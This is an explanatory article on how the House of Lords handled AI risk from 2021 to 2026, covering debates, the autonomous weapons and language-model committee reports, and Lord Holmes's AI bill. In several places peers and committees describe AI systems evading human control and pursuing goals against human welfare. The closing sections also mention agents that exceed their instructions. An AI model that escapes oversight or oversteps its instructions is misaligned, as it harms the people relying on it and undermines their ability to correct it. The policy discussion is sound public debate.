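# The House of Lords and AI risk, 2021 to 2025

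## How the Lords works, and its July 2023 debate on advanced AI

The House of Lords is the second chamber of the UK Parliament. Unlike members of the House of Commons, its members are not elected by the public. Between 2021 and 2025 most members, known as peers, were life peers, appointed by the monarch on the prime minister's advice. Up to 92 others sat through inherited titles, and up to 26 were Church of England bishops. Many peers follow a party, but crossbenchers belong to none, and many of them joined the Lords after careers in science, medicine, law or the armed forces.

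Peers can debate any subject, question ministers, set up select committees to hold inquiries, and amend or delay bills, but they cannot make an elected government do anything. A Lords amendment goes back to the Commons, where the government usually has the votes to reject it. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the Commons can also pass most of its own bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year. So on AI, peers had to rely on persuasion, publicity and ministers' reluctance to lose parliamentary time.

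### AI in the Lords before 2023

In June 2017 the House set up a select committee on AI under Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) gives its remit as considering the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in the technology. Lord Clement-Jones later recalled in Hansard (2022), the official record of Parliament's debates, that the committee thought blanket regulation inappropriate and recommended that the government look for gaps in existing rules. The committee also drew up five principles for an AI code, the last of which was that nobody should give an AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

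In a follow-up report in December 2020, peers wanted ministers to move from deciding what the ethics of AI were to building them into real systems, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020).

Other Lords committees touched on the subject. The Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which reported in December 2021, questioned researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence about dangers from technology. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee examined AI in criminal justice.

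Ten peers spoke in the debate on the follow-up report on 25 May 2022, mostly about data, skills, bias and autonomous weapons. Lord Evans of Weardale, a former head of MI5, wanted each sector's existing regulator to oversee AI. Lord Clement-Jones now thought some rules had to apply across all sectors. Loss of control hardly came up, although Hansard records Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, warning that weapons with more general AI might develop too fast for humans to keep up. The minister promised that the government would publish a White Paper on AI governance later that year.

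The Conservative government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in March 2023, set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means for people to contest decisions. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply these principles and created no new regulator or legal duty. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, has pointed out that the principles covered uses of AI and not the technology itself.

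### Lord Ravensdale's case

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 debate and the White Paper. On 24 July 2023 Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher and a project director at the engineering firm Atkins, opened a debate on advanced AI, its risks and its regulation. It was a take-note debate, in which the House makes no decision. Members use these debates to "draw the government's attention to concerns", according to UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Lord Ravensdale told the House that several crossbenchers had proposed the subject (Hansard, 2023). One of them was Baroness Kidron, who did not speak in the debate.

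Lord Ravensdale saw benefits in the technology. He described a project to move the complete design of a nuclear reactor, hundreds of thousands of documents, from an old computer system to a new one. The original plan was for eight graduate engineers to copy it across by hand. Instead, his young colleagues wrote software that did the work in months.

Lord Ravensdale applied an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman to the possible emergence of superintelligence, and concluded that the country should invest now. Weitzman had justified heavy spending on climate change by pointing to the worst outcomes, even if they were unlikely. The argument relies on expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of losing £10 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of £100 billion, so a low probability is not in itself a reason to spend nothing.

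He gave no probability of his own, so it is unclear how large the investment should be. Climate economists can start from estimated ranges for how far the planet may warm, but nobody has comparable estimates for superintelligence. Instead of numbers, he gave the example of the Aztecs, who had nothing in their history to warn them of the Spanish ships that arrived in 1519.

He then argued that government could not regulate what it did not understand, and he doubted that ministers or anyone in the chamber had a fully worked-out plan. The state would have to learn by doing, with its own AI research capability and with regulation developing alongside the research. His model was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body for high-risk research with unusual freedom to choose its projects. He had helped to shape the Act behind it, and he said that a government department or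 a traditional public research organisation would not work. Ministers could found a sister organisation ("ARIA-AI") or fund an AI programme inside ARIA. He said they should also put the White Paper's five principles into law in the near term and give regulators stronger powers, which he called "the bones of an AI Bill".

The plan looks weakest on cost. Lord Ravensdale himself estimated that the computing capacity the government hoped to have by 2026 would let the entire British state train a single model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI did. A public laboratory on that budget would be studying systems that the companies had already surpassed. He recognised this problem and told ministers to commit fully or not proceed at all.

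Lord Harries of Pentregarth feared that a body charged with promoting innovation would neglect the ethics, so he wanted a separate one for AI that was still close to the research. His model was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the UK's fertility regulator, on which he had served. There, a group of scientists watches for new developments and a committee then considers the legal and ethical implications.

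### Extinction, fragile networks and scaremongering

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, spent his five minutes on the possible extinction of humanity. He said AI systems might become better than human institutions at solving strategic problems, and so disempower people altogether. He added that two decades of research had produced no significant progress on control or on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). He quoted a recent statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, in which leaders of the main AI companies joined academics in ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

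Lord Fairfax based most of that case on who was worried. People's warnings about their own products deserve some weight, but he said very little about how a system would get from outsmarting institutions to destroying humanity. The measures he proposed were also mild compared with the danger he described: risk assessments, outside audits, incident reporting and a summit that did not let the technology companies regulate themselves.

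Lord Rees of Ludlow, then the Astronomer Royal, had co-founded the existential risk centre at Cambridge, but he thought that talk of human extinction "may be scaremongering". He worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about societies coming to depend on interconnected networks. The failure of one could bring down the electricity grid, GPS or the internet, and the breakdown could cascade around the world. He still put the misuse or malfunction of AI on the scale of a pandemic. His scenario requires only more reliance on existing kinds of machine, which makes it easier to plan for. He wanted developers to test new algorithms before wide release, much as drug companies test medicines.

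The most concrete danger described in the debate was the use of AI to find new chemical weapons. Drug researchers use AI models and public data on toxicity to discard molecules that would poison patients. Lord Anderson of Ipswich, a crossbencher who had just reviewed the UK's surveillance law, explained that someone could use the same tools to search for poisonous molecules instead. A recent paper had shown that this could identify previously unknown chemical warfare agents, though an attacker would still have to make them.

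Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from present risks and opportunities. Her committee had just begun an inquiry into large language models. She also said it was convenient for the "big tech bros" that so few people understood what was going on, and she feared that a few companies would end up with all the power.

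Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher who had served on the 2017–18 committee, said he had heard on a podcast that half of leading AI researchers put the chance of extinction through loss of control at 10 per cent or more. He found the figure alarming but saw no existential threat "while the focus is on narrow AI", and he considered general AI still theoretical.

That reply depends entirely on AI staying narrow. In its briefing for the debate, the House of Lords Library (2023) defined narrow AI as a system that performs one specific task and cannot adapt to another. It described models like ChatGPT as adaptable to a wide range of tasks they had not been explicitly trained for. These models did not meet the Library's definition of general AI, which required understanding on a par with humans, but they did not fit Lord St John's safe category either.

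Hansard records two speakers who doubted that any one country could act on these worries alone. Lord Watson of Wyre Forest called the situation an international prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by pressing ahead although all would be safer if all held back. Lord Skidelsky thought no state would give up AI work that promised it a military advantage. He dismissed the idea of a pause, saying that in such a race "the race itself has to stop".

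Lord Clement-Jones was the White Paper's sharpest critic. He agreed with much of its account of the risks, but said that in practice it amounted to "toothless exhortation" by sectoral regulators, and to no regulation at all where a sector had no regulator. He said equality law might cover a biased system and data protection law might cover misused data, but developers had no existing duty to build in transparency or accountability, and liability for an AI system's performance was very unclear. He wanted risk-based law across all sectors, with extra rules for some, such as finance. This was a change from 2018, when the committee he chaired had rejected blanket regulation. Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, thought the government had the balance right and should never copy the European Union's more prescriptive approach. Lord Holmes of Richmond, also a Conservative, asked for an AI officer on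 the board of every business above a certain size.

Viscount Camrose answered for the government. He said that superintelligence was among the risks that were difficult to quantify, and that the central functions planned in the White Paper would scan for and assess AI risks, including existential ones. He pointed to £900 million for computing and £100 million for a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Its chair, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Camrose also restated the government's reading of copyright law. He described the White Paper as a first step and said ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed". He did not agree to put the principles into law, and he did not address the proposal for an ARIA-style body.

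The taskforce was the nearest thing to what Lord Ravensdale wanted, and ministers had announced it before he spoke. Its successor, the AI Safety Institute, followed in November 2023. The institute tests companies' models, which is a cheaper way to understand them than building rival models but depends on the companies' voluntary agreement. Lord Ravensdale had ended his speech by hoping for an AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, but it did not include one.

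Of the 28 speakers, 15 were crossbenchers, six Labour, five Conservative, one a Liberal Democrat and one a bishop. Lord Bassam of Brighton, speaking for the Labour opposition, attributed the imbalance to the crossbenchers' independence and expertise. Their expertise was mostly in fields that AI was about to affect, such as surgery, the military, intellectual property and journalism. Viscount Chandos wondered who, in or out of government, really understood the technology.

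### Superintelligence in January 2026

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. No bill had appeared by the start of 2026, according to the House of Lords Library, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had told MPs that she was considering specific areas rather than one all-encompassing law. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had spoken of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, though he said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

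Lord Fairfax used that warning to secure a short debate on loss of control on 8 January 2026. He was far more specific than in 2023. According to Hansard (2026), he asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, to prevent its development on UK soil, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. He thought there might be only five years to act. Baroness Cass feared there were fewer, and Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park backed a prohibition until someone knows how to control such a system.

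Other peers were also uneasy, but for different reasons. Baroness Kidron saw a nearer danger in a state running its defence and public services on American systems that it could neither inspect nor stop using. The Green peer Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle doubted that large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and worried about what would happen to AI-dependent services in a power cut. Viscount Camrose, by then in opposition, asked for an agreed international definition of general AI before anything else.

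Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted none of Lord Fairfax's three requests. He said that the institute, which ministers had renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 models, and that up to £15 million would go to research on keeping advanced systems controllable. He also said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether that would let developers of general AI escape regulation. The minister answered that AI has many layers, from infrastructure to data to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

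On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked an oral question about the international side of superintelligence. Baroness Harding of Winscombe used it to press for an ethics commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. Baroness Harding had argued on 8 January that Warnock's committee set a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. According to Hansard, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied by praising the institute's existing work.

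Three days later Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He wanted development to proceed only if it was safe and controllable, under an agreement between states. He cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear treaty of the 1980s as proof that rivals can make such agreements even in difficult times.

Five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister in Hansard (2026) favoured a moratorium or prohibition: Lord Hunt, Lord Strasburger, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee and the Bishop of Hereford. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was US president. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, called it unenforceable and suggested consulting on whether to give the institute legal power to make companies open their models for testing. Lord Patel agreed that moratoriums do not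 work, and Lord Stevenson of Balmacara wanted an assurance that the government would not suppress the research.

Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, made the fullest case against a moratorium. He argued that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium and huge plants that other countries can see, and North Korea built one anyway. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, so a one-sided halt would give the lead to the worst actors. This argument weakens the case for Lord Fairfax's ban on UK soil more than the case for Lord Hunt's international agreement. It also assumes that superintelligence would be easier to hide, which Lord Goldsmith had already disputed on 8 January. He said the most advanced systems depend on massive data centres and on chips made by a scarce supply of specialised machines, and that governments can monitor both. Whether a moratorium could work depends a good deal on which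 of them is right about the hardware, and neither debate settled that question.

Lord Fairfax, Lord Hunt, Baroness Foster and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick all thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI and has the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. Lord Fairfax said it had helped him prepare his speech. Campaign groups brief peers on every subject, and these peers were open about the help. On 8 January Lord Goldsmith warned of being left "scrambling for retroactive solutions", and on 29 January Baroness Foster warned of being caught "scrambling with retroactive fixes". The similar wording suggests a shared briefing, and speeches based on the same briefing only weakly corroborate each other.

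Baroness Lloyd had written in December, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". She did not mention a moratorium in her reply to Lord Hunt's debate. She defended regulation at the point of use, described the institute's work with partners abroad, and declined to speculate about legislation. She argued that Britain would be safest if it were a leader in developing and deploying AI.

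## Two select committee reports: autonomous weapons and large language models

Two Lords select committees published reports on AI in the winter of 2023–24. A select committee can spend months on a subject that a debate covers in an afternoon, and ministers have to answer its recommendations in writing. The committee that examined autonomous weapons wanted ministers to define limits before going much further. The committee that examined large language models thought ministers had become too focused on the most extreme dangers.

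### Lord Browne's amendments

Lord Browne of Ladyton proposed an amendment on autonomous weapons in March 2021, when the Lords was considering a bill to protect British troops from prosecution over operations abroad. Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces, backed it. The amendment would have given the defence secretary three months to commission a review of the legal risks that growing autonomy created for personnel, and a year to report to Parliament, according to Hansard's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill Debate* (2021).

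Lord Browne's example was a drone operator in a British control room who supports troops abroad. The bill covered only people deployed on overseas operations, for conduct outside the British Isles. He asked whether the operator counted, and thought a court might one day disagree with whatever a minister answered. The minister offered him a meeting. Lord Browne withdrew the amendment but warned that the issue would return, and in September he proposed the same text again for the House of Lords' *Armed Forces Bill* (2021). That November, Lord Houghton complained in Hansard's *Armed Forces Bill Debate* (2021) that the Ministry of Defence spent most of its time on the crisis of the moment and very little on strategic foresight.

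The amendment would not have restricted any weapon, and ministers were firmly against new restrictions. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022), Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, told the Bishop in September 2022 that the UK opposed new binding rules. She said that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covered every weapon, and that a treaty would have to ban undefined systems because states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was.

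### Proceed with Caution

The House set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023, at Lord Clement-Jones's suggestion. Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher and former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it. The members included Lord Browne, Lord Houghton, Lord Fairfax, the Bishop of Coventry and Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative former defence minister. Two academic lawyers and a Red Cross legal adviser appeared at the first session (House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, 2023). By June the committee was questioning a software engineer and a researcher from Cambridge's existential risk centre. Members also visited the military's joint headquarters at Northwood.

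Their report, *Proceed with Caution*, came out on 1 December 2023 and proposed the definition that Baroness Goldie had found missing. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". A partially autonomous weapon makes only some of those decisions itself.

Ministers declined to adopt these definitions or any others. In the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), published that February, they said that people tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons. Their colleague Baroness Goldie had earlier opposed a treaty partly because nobody had agreed on a definition. Ministers also objected that the committee defined these weapons by what they could do, which might include a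 system whose operators never let it act alone. That criticism is fair, but ministers could have addressed it by proposing different wording.

The refusal makes one of the government's promises hard to check. In the debate on the report (Hansard, 2024), the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Lord Hamilton had just described Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. Whether keeping Phalanx breaks the promise depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Even the committee's definition would leave some doubt, because it refers to lethal force and Phalanx shoots at missiles.

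The committee and the Ministry of Defence agreed on the principle of human control, and the ministry accepted that accountability can never pass to a machine. The committee wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly when it selects and attacks targets. The ministry promised "context-appropriate human involvement", and explained that a ship defending itself against fast missiles might need more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. It said people exercise control by testing a system, setting its limits, monitoring it and investigating what it did. People could do much of this without anyone approving a particular attack.

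Human approval of a target may involve little scrutiny. Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, a Conservative member of the committee, cited reports that Israeli officers using a targeting system called Lavender considered each target for 20 seconds.

The committee also asked how Britain's legal reviews of new weapons would deal with systems that keep learning after deployment. It wanted ministers to set thresholds for a fresh review. They said they would review a weapon again after a material change, but did not say how much change would be material.

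The committee and the government disagreed more sharply over nuclear weapons. The committee wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Lord Lisvane accepted that AI could improve early warning, but he feared that it would shorten the time for decisions, that an enemy might hack it or poison its training data, and that officers might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. The government promised only to keep "human political control" of the weapons, whatever use it made of AI, and urged other nuclear states to do the same. That control would not remove the danger Lord Lisvane described, because a prime minister could still act on a false alarm from an AI.

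The committee also called for a swift international agreement to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Ministers preferred to work through a group of government experts at the United Nations. They pointed out that Britain had co-sponsored draft articles there in March 2023 and had since supported a mandate for the group to draw up elements of a possible instrument. The Earl of Minto told peers that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries", who would ignore it while Britain obeyed.

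The government was more receptive on parliamentary accountability, which it agreed was of "paramount importance", but Lord Lisvane complained that it had not shown how accountability would work. It also resisted publishing its annual spending on military AI, comparing the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. But the Earl of Minto gave peers figures of £115 million for AI research over three years and perhaps £400 million for wider activities.

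The committee won some practical changes. It had found little evidence of the transparency that ministers claimed, and asked them to make the ministry's AI ethics panel more open. By April 2024 the ministry had published the panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes from all six meetings. The ministry also agreed that operators need training in a system's limits and in the law, and said it would explore licensing operators.

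### Caution against speed

Lord Lisvane gave the government's response "two cheers" when peers debated it on 19 April 2024. Lord Browne compared regulating autonomous weapons without defining them to making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret and whose existence was only a rumour. Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, called the response tepid and sometimes wrong. He had wanted a formal way to keep the report up to date. The chip designer Nvidia, which appeared only in a footnote of the report, was by then the third most valuable company on the American stock market.

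Other members of the committee were more worried about delay. Lord Hamilton had feared that his colleagues would be Luddites and was relieved that they were not. He had signed the report but expected nothing to come of its call for international rules. Lord Houghton asked for an assurance that "undue caution" would not hold back progress. He called some of the expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers", and he declared advisory roles with three companies interested in military AI. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who was not on the committee, wanted the navy to "proceed with speed".

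Earl Attlee, a Conservative, gave the best argument on each side. He imagined an AI drone that finds an enemy battalion with its vehicles parked in the open and its soldiers sitting around campfires. A competent officer who had read the intelligence would see that the unit had given up, but the drone might attack. He then turned to Ukraine, where each side jams the signals between the other's drones and their operators. He said an army fighting for survival would have to use drones that could choose their own targets or lose the use of its drones. Jamming is a serious problem for any rule that requires a human to approve each strike, and nobody in the debate had an answer to it.

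Labour's spokeswoman, Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, thought the lack of a definition must make talks with allies and industry harder. Her party took office three months later. In June 2025 an MP asked whether the regulation of autonomous weapons was adequate. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, began his answer with the strategic defence review, which set the direction of British defence policy going into 2026. The review includes plans for "dynamic networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems", according to Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

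### The language-model inquiry

The Communications and Digital Committee began its inquiry in July 2023 under Baroness Stowell, who had warned peers against scaremongering earlier that month. Its 13 members included Baroness Harding and Lord Hall of Birkenhead, a former BBC director-general. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, advised the committee. It heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and visited Google. It chose to look only three years ahead, to early 2027.

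The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) came out on 2 February. The committee expected the technology to matter as much as the invention of the internet, and made ten core recommendations to the government:

1. Prepare quickly for international competition and technological turbulence.
2. Stop large firms from capturing regulation, and make market competition an explicit aim.
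3. Avoid favouring either closed models or open ones, which outsiders can download and adapt, and review the security risks.
4. Shift the strategy back towards opportunity.
5. Invest in computing power, skills and university spin-outs, and explore a language model under British government control.
6. Resolve the dispute over copyright, with new law if necessary.
7. Move faster against immediate risks such as cybercrime and disinformation.
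8. Study catastrophic risks, and require safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models.
9. Give regulators more support and some of them stronger powers, and review legal liability.
10. Regulate proportionately, beginning with accredited standards and common auditing methods.

The fourth recommendation came from a complaint about how policy had changed during 2023. In April ministers had asked the Foundation Model Taskforce to build British AI capability and encourage adoption. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute, and ministers had disbanded two advisory bodies with broader interests. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The committee agreed and argued that Britain would struggle to lead on safety without the companies and universities that train the experts.

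Government spending gives the charge less support. Michelle Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, replied that the government had committed £1.5 billion to computing and £100 million to the institute. The government's chief scientific adviser had told the committee that the work remained balanced although the rhetoric had changed.

The committee used "regulatory capture" to mean rules that serve a few companies instead of the public. It might happen through lobbying, or because officials know too little and rely on a small group of industry experts. Some witnesses suspected that big developers talked up distant catastrophes to win rules that would keep out competitors. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, warned of a "government-protected cartel". Investors in smaller AI companies have their own reasons to oppose such rules, and the committee noted that interests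 partly shaped the evidence on open and closed models. The dangers that big developers describe may be real even if the developers benefit from describing them.

The committee wanted officials to have outsiders challenge their policies, and to measure how new rules affect competition. It also looked at Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who had invested heavily in AI companies. It found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy, but asked for public confirmation, within six months of such appointments, that conflicts of interest had been dealt with. Baroness Stowell later welcomed the department's publication of senior figures' interests.

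### Three grades of risk

The committee measured harm on a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers to the country. It treated existential risk separately.

| Risk | What the committee meant | Its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Cyber-attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation, with "minor to moderate" effects (on the scale, up to 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds) | The most immediate security risks over three years |
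| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 UK deaths, or tens of billions of pounds in damage | Not likely within three years, but possible |
| Existential | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten |

The near-term risks came mainly from language models making existing crimes cheaper. Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia's disinformation campaign in the 2016 American election cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000. He said the models' safeguards stopped only 15 per cent of requests for disinformation.

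The committee gave three examples of catastrophic risk: a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, hacking tools that improve themselves, and the sudden failure of a model connected to the power or water supply. Researchers had already shown that language models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. The committee was most troubled that nobody had agreed on warning signs. It asked the institute to publish some as an immediate priority, and said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments would be naïve.

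The committee was more dismissive of existential risk. It described how people might gradually hand over control to systems they no longer understand, or how an AI might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. It cited *Proceed with Caution* on the danger of relying on AI in nuclear strategy. It then called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and hoped they would decline.

The committee's own forecast does not justify that word. If "highly likely" means 90 per cent, there is a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade, and almost any amount of concern would be reasonable. If the committee meant a far smaller chance, it should have said so. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had told the committee that language models were only a piece of the puzzle and could not make and carry out long-term plans. He also could not say with any certainty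 that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this.

### The response and the November debate

Donelan agreed with much of the report. The government was building a register of AI risks, from bias to catastrophe, as the committee had wanted. The institute would test models for misuse, loss of control and harm to society, but she did not promise a list of warning signs. She rejected a state language model for now, because the market was changing too quickly and the project might not be feasible.

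She accepted the reasoning for mandatory tests but postponed legislation. She wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate, and that companies' voluntary promises needed monitoring because the companies were competing with each other. But she would not "rush to regulate" before the government understood the risks. Her officials had also found that businesses using AI might be liable for faults that arose while someone else was developing the model, and that existing law made it hard to hold the developer responsible. Baroness Stowell complained mainly about copyright, calling the government's work on it "inadequate and deteriorating", according to *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

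Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had come to power. Baroness Stowell said the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunity, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). She still wanted mandatory safety tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models. She also said better warning signs were particularly important now that AI would increasingly be able to direct itself.

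Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, was deeply worried by the "breakneck pace" of development with almost no regulation outside the European Union. He thought international rules might limit misuse but doubted they could reach every bad actor, and he saw no obvious answer to a loss of control over the technology itself. He recalled asking Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to warn about AI, whether there was any good news, and Hinton replied that it was a good time to be 76. Strasburger was "not happy to rely on hope" about existential risk, to which the committee had given seven paragraphs out of 259.

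Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, also took the risk of extinction seriously. He agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but thought the possibility needed a regulatory response, as in medicine or defence. Lord Kamall, a Conservative member, was more concerned about trusting systems that invent facts, especially when they make decisions about patients.

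### The forecasts in late 2026

With a few months of the committee's three-year forecast left, no AI system has caused a disaster in Britain that the committee would class as catastrophic. The forecast has held so far, but it probably would have held even if the true risk had been several times higher than the committee believed. The committee's worst case for disinformation, a national election whose result people dispute for years, did not happen at the July 2024 general election. The committee was also right that open models would spread and improve without overtaking the best closed ones.

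The report on large language models was less successful in judging how long the models' reassuring weaknesses would last. In early 2024 it listed multi-step tasks among the things they struggled with, although it expected some improvement. By 2026 AI agents were planning and carrying out long software projects with little supervision. This is well short of what they would need to overcome human resistance, but it is real progress on the ability that Professor Russell had said was missing.

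The agents also reveal a gap in how the committee graded risks. Its near-term security risks all involved people misusing AI, and it discussed loss of control mainly as an existential risk. But an agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage, small or large, even when no user is malicious and humanity is not threatened. This strengthens the committee's case for mandatory tests, which Parliament has not acted on.

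## Lord Holmes's AI bill and the case for a general AI law

On 22 November 2023, Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill to replace the White Paper's voluntary approach with a statute. It was a private member's bill, one from a member who is not a minister, and few of these become law without government support. The bill was five pages long and applied to every kind of AI in every industry.

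### The nine clauses

Clause 1 of the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* would have required the government to create an AI Authority. Existing regulators would have kept their responsibilities. The authority would have checked that they took account of AI and did so consistently, and looked for areas that none of them covered. It would also have reviewed whether the laws on product safety, privacy and consumer protection were adequate, monitored risks across the economy and accredited independent auditors.

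Clause 2 listed principles to which the authority "must have regard", starting with the White Paper's five. Lord Holmes added others, such as designing AI to include disabled, older and poorer people, and keeping burdens on business in proportion to the benefits. Such a duty is weak in law, because a body can consider a principle and still decide against it.

Clause 3 covered regulatory sandboxes, which are small, supervised trials of new products on real customers. Britain had pioneered them for financial technology in 2016, and Lord Holmes said more than 50 jurisdictions had copied the idea.

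Clauses 4 and 5 would have affected companies most. They would have required any business that developed, deployed or used AI to have an AI officer, responsible for keeping its use safe, ethical and unbiased, and to let accredited auditors inspect its systems. Anyone training an AI would have had to give the authority a record of all third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. But the bill would have let ministers decide that consent was implied unless the owner opted out. Suppliers would also have had to put "health warnings" and labels on products involving AI.

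Clause 6 required a long-term programme of public engagement, which Lord Holmes thought was probably the most important part of the bill. The last three clauses dealt with definitions, penalties and where the law applied.

The bill left most of this for ministers to set out later in regulations, with no deadline. Ministers could have created offences and fines, but the bill itself contained none. Its definition of AI was so broad that a corner shop using a chatbot to write its adverts would have needed an AI officer. Lord Holmes replied that the officer was a role that did not necessarily need a dedicated person, and that proportionality applied throughout the bill. However, the text required only the authority to have regard to proportionality, and ministers, not the authority, would have written the rules on AI officers.

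### A rejected job applicant

One of Lord Holmes's examples was a job applicant whom an AI system leaves off a shortlist, perhaps without her knowing that AI was involved. The bill would have required the employer's AI officer to keep the use of the screening software free of bias, even if the employer had bought it from another company. Auditors could have inspected both the employer and the supplier, and might have found that the software marked down people who had taken time out to raise children.

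The applicant would have gained much less. The bill required suppliers to warn their "customers", but the software company's customer is the employer. She might not have counted as anyone's customer, in which case nobody would have had to tell her that software had rejected her application.

Even if she had found out, the bill would have given her no new way to complain. It included redress among its principles, but no clause gave individuals a right to an explanation, a human review or compensation, so she would still have depended on equality and data protection law. Lord Clement-Jones told the House that no effective regulator covered private workplaces, so the authority would probably have identified recruitment as a gap in regulation. Ministers would then have had to decide whether to fill it.

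### What the bill left out

The bill had no duties specific to the most capable models and set no threshold of computing power, the usual way to single out the largest models. One of its principles was that businesses should test AI thoroughly, but it would not have required developers to show anyone the results before releasing a model. It also would not have required anyone to report accidents or given anyone the power to stop a release.

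The bill was therefore about everyday harms such as biased decisions, hidden uses of AI and the copying of creative work. It would have done very little about a model that helps a terrorist or escapes human control, though the authority could have noticed such a danger and warned ministers.

Lord Fairfax, who worried most about extinction, strongly supported the bill anyway. He quoted a new statement by Western and Chinese scientists, who wanted governments to register AI models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. The bill did not include this. He also called for a single, expert and very well-funded regulator, although Lord Holmes had just assured the House that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator".

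### The arguments of March 2024

Peers debated the bill on 22 March 2024. According to Hansard, Lord Holmes asked, "If not now, when?" He also asked those who preferred to wait what they would know in 12 months about consumer protection, labelling or intellectual property that they did not know already.

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, made the strongest case for one set of rules. He said that 19th-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of responding to new technology with separate rules for individual markets. He wanted simple principles, self-regulation backed by the courts and Parliament, and a regulator independent of government. The authority proposed in the bill would not really have been independent, because a minister could have changed its functions or dissolved it with the approval of both Houses.

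Baroness Stowell could not support the bill because she disagreed with the whole concept of an AI authority. She preferred her committee's plan to strengthen existing regulators, and repeated its warning that new rules could entrench the biggest companies. Lord Vaizey of Didcot, a former culture minister, said he generally favoured regulation but did not think it was time for an AI safety regulator. He thought AI could largely rely on self-regulation, as the internet's technical standards had long done. He broadly supported the government's policy, but admitted that he had to make up part of his answer when people at technology events asked him what it was.

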